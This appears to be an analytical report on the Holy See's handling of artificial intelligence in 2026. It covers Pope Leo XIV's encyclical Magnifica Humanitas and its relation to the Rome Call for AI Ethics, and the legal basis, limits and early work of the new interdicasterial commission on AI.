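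### What the encyclical takes up

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital. The Holy See released it ten days later with its *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

Leo XIV begins his discussion of AI by explaining that he won't treat the subject comprehensively because "authoritative contributions already exist", some of them within the Church. A footnote lists six: *Antiqua et Nova*, then two messages and a speech by Francis, a study by the International Theological Commission, and one of Leo's own messages. The list therefore includes advisory work, since the commission is a group of theologians who advise the Holy See. Neither the footnote nor the rest of the encyclical's chapter on AI mentions the Rome Call. The list need not be complete, but this would have been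 the natural place for the pope to acknowledge the Call if he regarded it as a source of his teaching.

He builds on *Antiqua et Nova* in discussing responsibility, citing its two paragraphs on who is accountable and what goals people give to AI systems. He adds the position of those who suffer harm, and defines accountability to include being able to challenge a decision and have the damage put right. In the hospital example, the patient's family should be able to find out who was responsible, dispute the decision and obtain some remedy.

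He then argues that it is "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", which bears on any voluntary code. He says societies also need strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job. The Call never claimed to replace these, and the pope made much the same point at the Academy for Life's meeting that October.

Leo XIV also writes that making AI more moral "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few," and he wants people to be able to debate openly the ethical frameworks that developers use. The Call does reasonably well here, since its principles are public and anyone can criticise them. But each company decides for itself what "impartiality" means in a particular product, and the Call doesn't oblige it to explain its choice. The pope's concern applies much more to those choices than to the six principles.

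### Pegoraro's claim of confirmation

On the afternoon of 25 May, the day the encyclical came out, the Academy for Life held a conference on AI and human dignity at the Lateran Palace in Rome. The subject was how AI, ageing populations and changes in work affect one another. The Academy's partner was Deloitte Central Mediterranean, part of the consulting firm Deloitte. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, opened the conference with Fabio Pompei, Deloitte's regional chief executive, and Qu Dongyu, the director-general of the FAO and one of the Call's first signatories.

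Pegoraro said that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). The Call's website presents this confirmation as coming from the current debate on AI, governance, work and the protection of vulnerable people. Pegoraro didn't quite say that the pope had confirmed the Call, though a listener could easily have understood him that way because he had spoken about the encyclical shortly before.

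In that looser sense he had a good case. Leo XIV shares the Call's concerns about opaque systems, bias and unclear responsibility, which the Academy had raised six years earlier. The evidence does not show that the encyclical endorses the Call as a method. The pope cites other texts, and he considers statements of ethics insufficient without law and oversight.

### Is an ethical code enough?

A week before Pegoraro spoke, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, was much more critical of ethical codes. He told reporters on 18 May that a set of guidelines alone is "a cold code of regulations" and that technology giants driven by profit "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He asked who had abided by the many charters of human rights. In his view, people's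 hearts have to change.

In September 2025 Leo XIV had supported part of this view, telling Staglianò's academy that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough, because ethics needs an account of what a human being is.

The report of the press conference doesn't mention the Rome Call, but Staglianò's remarks contain two objections that could fairly be made to it. One is that the Call has no means of enforcement. This is a valid objection, but it also applies to Staglianò's alternative, because an executive's change of heart is at least as hard to verify as compliance with a principle. The pope's own answer to the problem includes laws and independent oversight.

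Staglianò's academy also works with companies, much as the Academy for Life does. Early in 2026 it quietly started an observatory on digital technology and the environment, which aims to bring together businesses, scientists, local farmers and Indigenous peoples to propose practical measures. One of its officers spoke of building a bridge to companies that already show "a certain sensitivity". These companies are the most likely to sign a voluntary code, and an observatory that depends on them has no more power than the Call over companies that stay away. The Academy of Theology has no seat on the joint commission, although Staglianò told Catholic News Service that the academy's work would be valuable to the commission.

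The other objection is that a code without an account of the human person has no foundation. The six principles don't explain why a person matters more than an efficient result, and the hospital example shows that this omission can change the answer. But the Call is meant for Muslims, Jews and companies with no religion as well as Catholics. Few signatories could have signed if the Academy had required them to accept the Christian account of the person. The objection is sound against reading the Call as a full statement of Catholic thinking on AI, but much weaker against the Call as an agreement among people who disagree about religion.

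Staglianò also criticized charters more harshly than the pope later did. In the encyclical, Leo XIV counts the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights among humanity's achievements because it gave people "a shared language" for affirming human dignity. He also quotes Paul VI's warning that proclaiming rights is vain unless everything is done to ensure that people respect them. The Rome Call has gone some way towards creating a shared language for AI, but Paul VI's warning applies to it too.

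## How the work is coordinated

Before May 2026, nobody had the job of coordinating the Holy See's work on artificial intelligence. The joint commission that Leo XIV approved that month gives each of the seven bodies a regular way to find out what the others are doing, but it can't direct their work.

### Before the joint commission

On the day the Holy See announced the commission, Gerard O'Connell wrote in the Jesuit magazine America that Curia offices and academies had held conferences and published texts on AI for a decade or more without official coordination. Gioino (2026) agreed in *Pope Leo launches an AI commission*, and included among the uncoordinated efforts the private meetings Vatican representatives had held for years with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco.

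The links that did exist were mostly personal. Paolo Benanti, scientific director of the Academy for Life's RenAIssance Foundation, often appeared alongside officials from other offices. The Vatican's speakers at a Rome conference on AI in June 2025 included Benanti, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who had just retired from the Academy, and senior officials of the Secretariat of State and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to *Pope*, a report on the USCCB website. In spring 2026 Benanti and Paul Tighe of Culture and Education spoke at a seminar moderated by an editor from the Dicastery for Communication. Giribaldi and Rogacin (2026) reported in *Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican* that Tighe wanted the Church to promote global governance of AI. Their report came out two days before the pope approved the commission.

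The offices organised fewer events together. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI* mentions a conference for 400 people that the Academy for Life and the Vatican's education department ran in May 2025, but the conference was about bioethics. In March 2026 the Secretariat for the Economy and the Holy See's labour office held a seminar on the potential and challenges of AI, according to Vatican City State. Neither office is among the commission's seven members, so some of the work is done outside the commission. The closest cooperation on AI was probably *Antiqua et Nova*, which two dicasteries wrote together.

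Papal speeches also linked the offices. Francis spoke about AI to the Academy for Life, the Minerva Dialogues and the Academy of Sciences. He also made AI the theme of his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, a theme the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development had announced the previous August. Every office could quote these texts, but the texts didn't oblige any office to tell the others about a planned conference or a new partner.

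No official or outside observer seems to have published an account of the offices duplicating each other's work or competing over AI. O'Connell and Gioino describe only a lack of coordination. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence of harmony, since officials would have good reason to keep quiet about a quarrel. The work certainly overlapped, because both the Academy for Life and the Academy of Sciences held meetings on AI with outside experts, but two meetings on one subject can be useful if they address different questions.

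### The rescript of 12 May 2026

The commission's legal basis is a rescript, a written record of a pope's decision on a matter brought to him. Leo XIV approved the commission on 3 May in an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, then prefect of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Czerny signed the rescript on 12 May, and the Holy See published it on 16 May, which some reports give as the date of approval.

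The English text, the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), begins with the pope's reasons: the recent acceleration in the use of AI, its possible effects on humanity, and the Church's concern for human dignity. Five short clauses follow:

1. **Members.** The commission has representatives from the dicasteries for Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication, and from the academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences.
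2. **Changes.** Any change to this composition needs the pope's approval.
3. **Representatives.** The head of each institution appoints one.
4. **Coordination.** The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates for one year, which the pope can renew. He then gives the task to one of the participating institutions, again for a year.
5. **Task.** The coordinating institution helps the members to collaborate and to exchange information about their AI activities and projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See".

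The second clause matters most to bodies outside the commission. The Pontifical Academy of Theology, for example, has its own project on digital technology but no seat, and the members can't give it one just by agreeing among themselves. It does have an indirect route to the commission because, as Catholic News Service noted, it works under the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

The English phrase "renewable if necessary" is slightly stricter than the Italian original in the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia SS.mi circa l’istituzione della Commissione Interdicasteriale sull’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), *eventualmente rinnovabile*, which is closer to "possibly renewable". The pope therefore doesn't have to find a second year necessary before he grants one.

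In both languages, the last clause lists policies as one of the subjects on which members exchange information. Gioino instead included "setting policies for AI use" in the commission's mandate, which is an easy misreading. The commission may well draft a policy, and its members have since discussed doing so, but nothing in the rescript would make it binding on a Curia office.

### Its legal basis and its limits

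Czerny set up the commission, with Leo XIV's approval, under article 28 §5 of *Praedicate Evangelium*, Francis's constitution for the Curia. Article 28 requires dicasteries to examine "jointly" any matter that falls within the remit of more than one of them, according to Aleteia's *From CDF to DDF and other highlights of Curia changes* (2022). The head of a dicastery may create an interdicasterial commission, one shared between dicasteries, to deal with such a matter, as katoliku.ee's *Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence* explains.

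AI fits the article well because it raises questions of doctrine, education, media and work at once. But the article covers cooperation between dicasteries, which would not by itself have brought in the three academies. They have seats because the pope approved a list that includes them.

The rescript gives the commission no power to approve, merge or stop a member's projects. It also sets no budget, voting procedure or deadline, and doesn't require members to report to the public. Suppose the Academy for Life and the Academy of Sciences each planned a conference on AI in medicine for the same month. The coordinator could make sure both knew and suggest a joint conference. If either refused, the coordinator could then, under the rescript, only take the matter to the pope, who has authority over both.

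The arrangement is weak for good reason. A commission with a veto would have put the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith under the direction of an equal, Integral Human Development, for a year. Academies also need some freedom to invite speakers whose views a Curia office might not want to be associated with. But this leaves coordination dependent on goodwill. A member that preferred to work alone could comply with the rescript by sending its representative to every meeting and describing its projects after it had settled them.

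### From the first meeting to December 2026

The commission first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. Representatives of all seven members described their work on AI, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). Czerny opened the meeting by pointing to the unprecedented pace of AI's development, its effect on human dignity, the growing dialogue between the Church and technology companies, and the response to *Magnifica Humanitas*.

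The participants also looked back at earlier work, including the Rome Call, the congress on AI ethics and Francis's peace message on AI. The mention of the Call was welcome for the Academy for Life, because Leo XIV had not mentioned it in his encyclical about three weeks earlier. But the dicastery's account does not suggest that the commission adopted the Call's six principles as a common standard, or that the other members agreed to promote them.

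The members broadly agreed that the commission should coordinate work within the Holy See, including reflection on how its own offices use AI, and offer guidance to the many initiatives elsewhere. The next steps "could include" mapping existing initiatives, collecting themes from the members and working on guidelines for the Holy See. The members also thought a website might be useful. The mapping is probably the most valuable of these proposals, because nobody can spot gaps or needless repetition without knowing what each office does.

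Three observers now also attend, from the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City State. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's page about the commission, *Pope Leo XIV*, lists them separately from the members. Their presence makes practical sense because guidelines for the Holy See's offices would affect diplomacy, staff and computer systems, and the seven members are not the main authorities on any of these. According to the page, the commission also has some work outside Rome, such as helping local churches with the problems that AI causes them.

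The members planned to meet again in mid-July. Little has been published about the later meetings. A list of news items on the website of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which runs to November 2026, includes a report on only the first meeting. Most of what outsiders know about the following months comes from Czerny.

On 6 December the news agency Rome Reports published comments in which Czerny said that the commission was "just getting started". InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) summarised them the next day. Czerny said the commission meets about once a month and aims to coordinate the Vatican's existing work, help draft guidelines, and stay in contact with people interested in the encyclical. He hoped to propose guidelines for the Curia and local churches, so that administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. The commission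 was still preparing its website and planned to ask dioceses in different countries what they were already doing.

The plans had therefore grown since June, when the members spoke only of guidelines for the Holy See. But seven months after the pope approved the commission, its guidelines were still to come, and apparently no map of initiatives had been published. That is slow for a subject whose pace Czerny called unprecedented, though not very slow for representatives of seven institutions who have met perhaps half a dozen times. The wider audience may also delay the text, since a parish secretary in Manila may have little use for advice that suits a department in Rome.

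### Czerny's position

Czerny turned 80 in July, and Sister Alessandra Smerilli succeeded him on 1 September as prefect of the dicastery that coordinates the commission, according to the dicastery's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect of the Dicastery* (2026). Smerilli, an economist, already knew this kind of work from helping to run the Vatican's commission on Covid-19, but she entrusted the coordination to Czerny, now prefect emeritus.

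Formally, the task belongs to the dicastery, and Czerny carries it out on Smerilli's behalf. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* and Vatican News' *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), among others, call him the commission's president, but the rescript creates no such office, and the title "president" overstates his power. If the pope chose another institution to coordinate after the first year, Czerny's present mandate would end with the dicastery's.

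He has still represented the commission in public. In November he spoke at a European forum on AI and, four days later, at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. Both talks drew on the encyclical's themes. Such talks help much more with his third aim, contact with people interested in the encyclical, than with coordination, which depends on less public work between the offices.

### Vatican City State's own commission

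A separate, older Vatican commission on AI puts into practice the AI guidelines of Vatican City State, the territory. The guidelines have been in force since 1 January 2025, under a decree of the commission that legislates for the state. Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate, appointed five officials to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Vatican City State, they come from the legal office, the telecommunications and information systems directorate, and the security and civil protection services. The Governorate's secretary-general presides, according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place*.

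| | Joint commission | Vatican City State's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Serves | The Holy See's offices and academies | The territory's administration |
| Members | One representative from each of seven institutions | Five officials of the Governorate |
| Basis | Rescript of May 2026 | Guidelines in force since January 2025 |
| Main work | Sharing information and preparing guidelines | Applying existing rules and monitoring risks |

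Under the state's guidelines, AI may help with legal research in the courts but may not influence a judge's decision, and at work it may improve training and safety but must not lead to discrimination, according to Digital Watch's *The guidelines on AI 2025*. The five officials also assess the effects of AI in reports twice a year. Gioino adds that the guidelines require people to disclose AI-generated content and forbid uses that conflict with the Church's mission.

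The Governorate has the narrower and easier job because it runs one administration and can give its staff instructions, while the joint commission has to find wording that a doctrine office, a scientific academy and eventually a diocese can all use. Since the Governorate has a seat as an observer, the commission can easily learn how the state's rules have worked before it proposes its own.

### The Academy for Life's seat

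The Academy for Life has one representative on the joint commission, like every other member, and the rescript doesn't rank the members. This is a gain for the Academy, which advises but doesn't govern. It now meets regularly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education, to which it has no other formal link, and with the doctrine office.

The Academy could also learn more about the companies that sign the Rome Call. The Minerva Dialogues concern AI, so the exchange of information should cover them. Officials probably wouldn't repeat what executives told them in confidence, but they could at least say which companies they were meeting and which subjects came up.

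The Academy does not lead the commission, which is a little surprising. When Leo XIV appointed Renzo Pegoraro as its president in May 2025, Religion News Service presented the Academy as the pope's means of giving priority to AI. A year later, Leo entrusted the coordination to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. The reason may be partly legal, since article 28 §5 leaves it to the head of a dicastery to set up such a commission, and Pegoraro doesn't head one. Staff may have mattered too. America magazine puts the dicastery's workforce at around 80, while the Academy relies on 159 academics spread across many countries. Neither reason explains why the pope chose Integral Human Development over the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which is responsible for relations with the world of technology.

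The pope could still name the Academy coordinator in a later year. Pegoraro's staff would then help the members exchange information, but would gain no authority over the other six institutions and could not require them to support the Rome Call.

The Academy has continued to run its own programme. It held its conference with Deloitte nine days after the Holy See announced the commission, and its meeting on the control of AI in October. Members of the commission attended the October meeting, which suggests that the Academy and the commission share information. However, the Academy did not need permission under the rescript to hold the meeting.

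The Holy See does not appear to have published the name of the Academy's representative. The dicastery's account of the first meeting names only Czerny and identifies the other participants by institution. GCatholic's *Interdicastery Commission on Articificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists only him. Anyone who wants to raise the Rome Call with the commission therefore has to write to its general address or ask the Academy to pass the message on.
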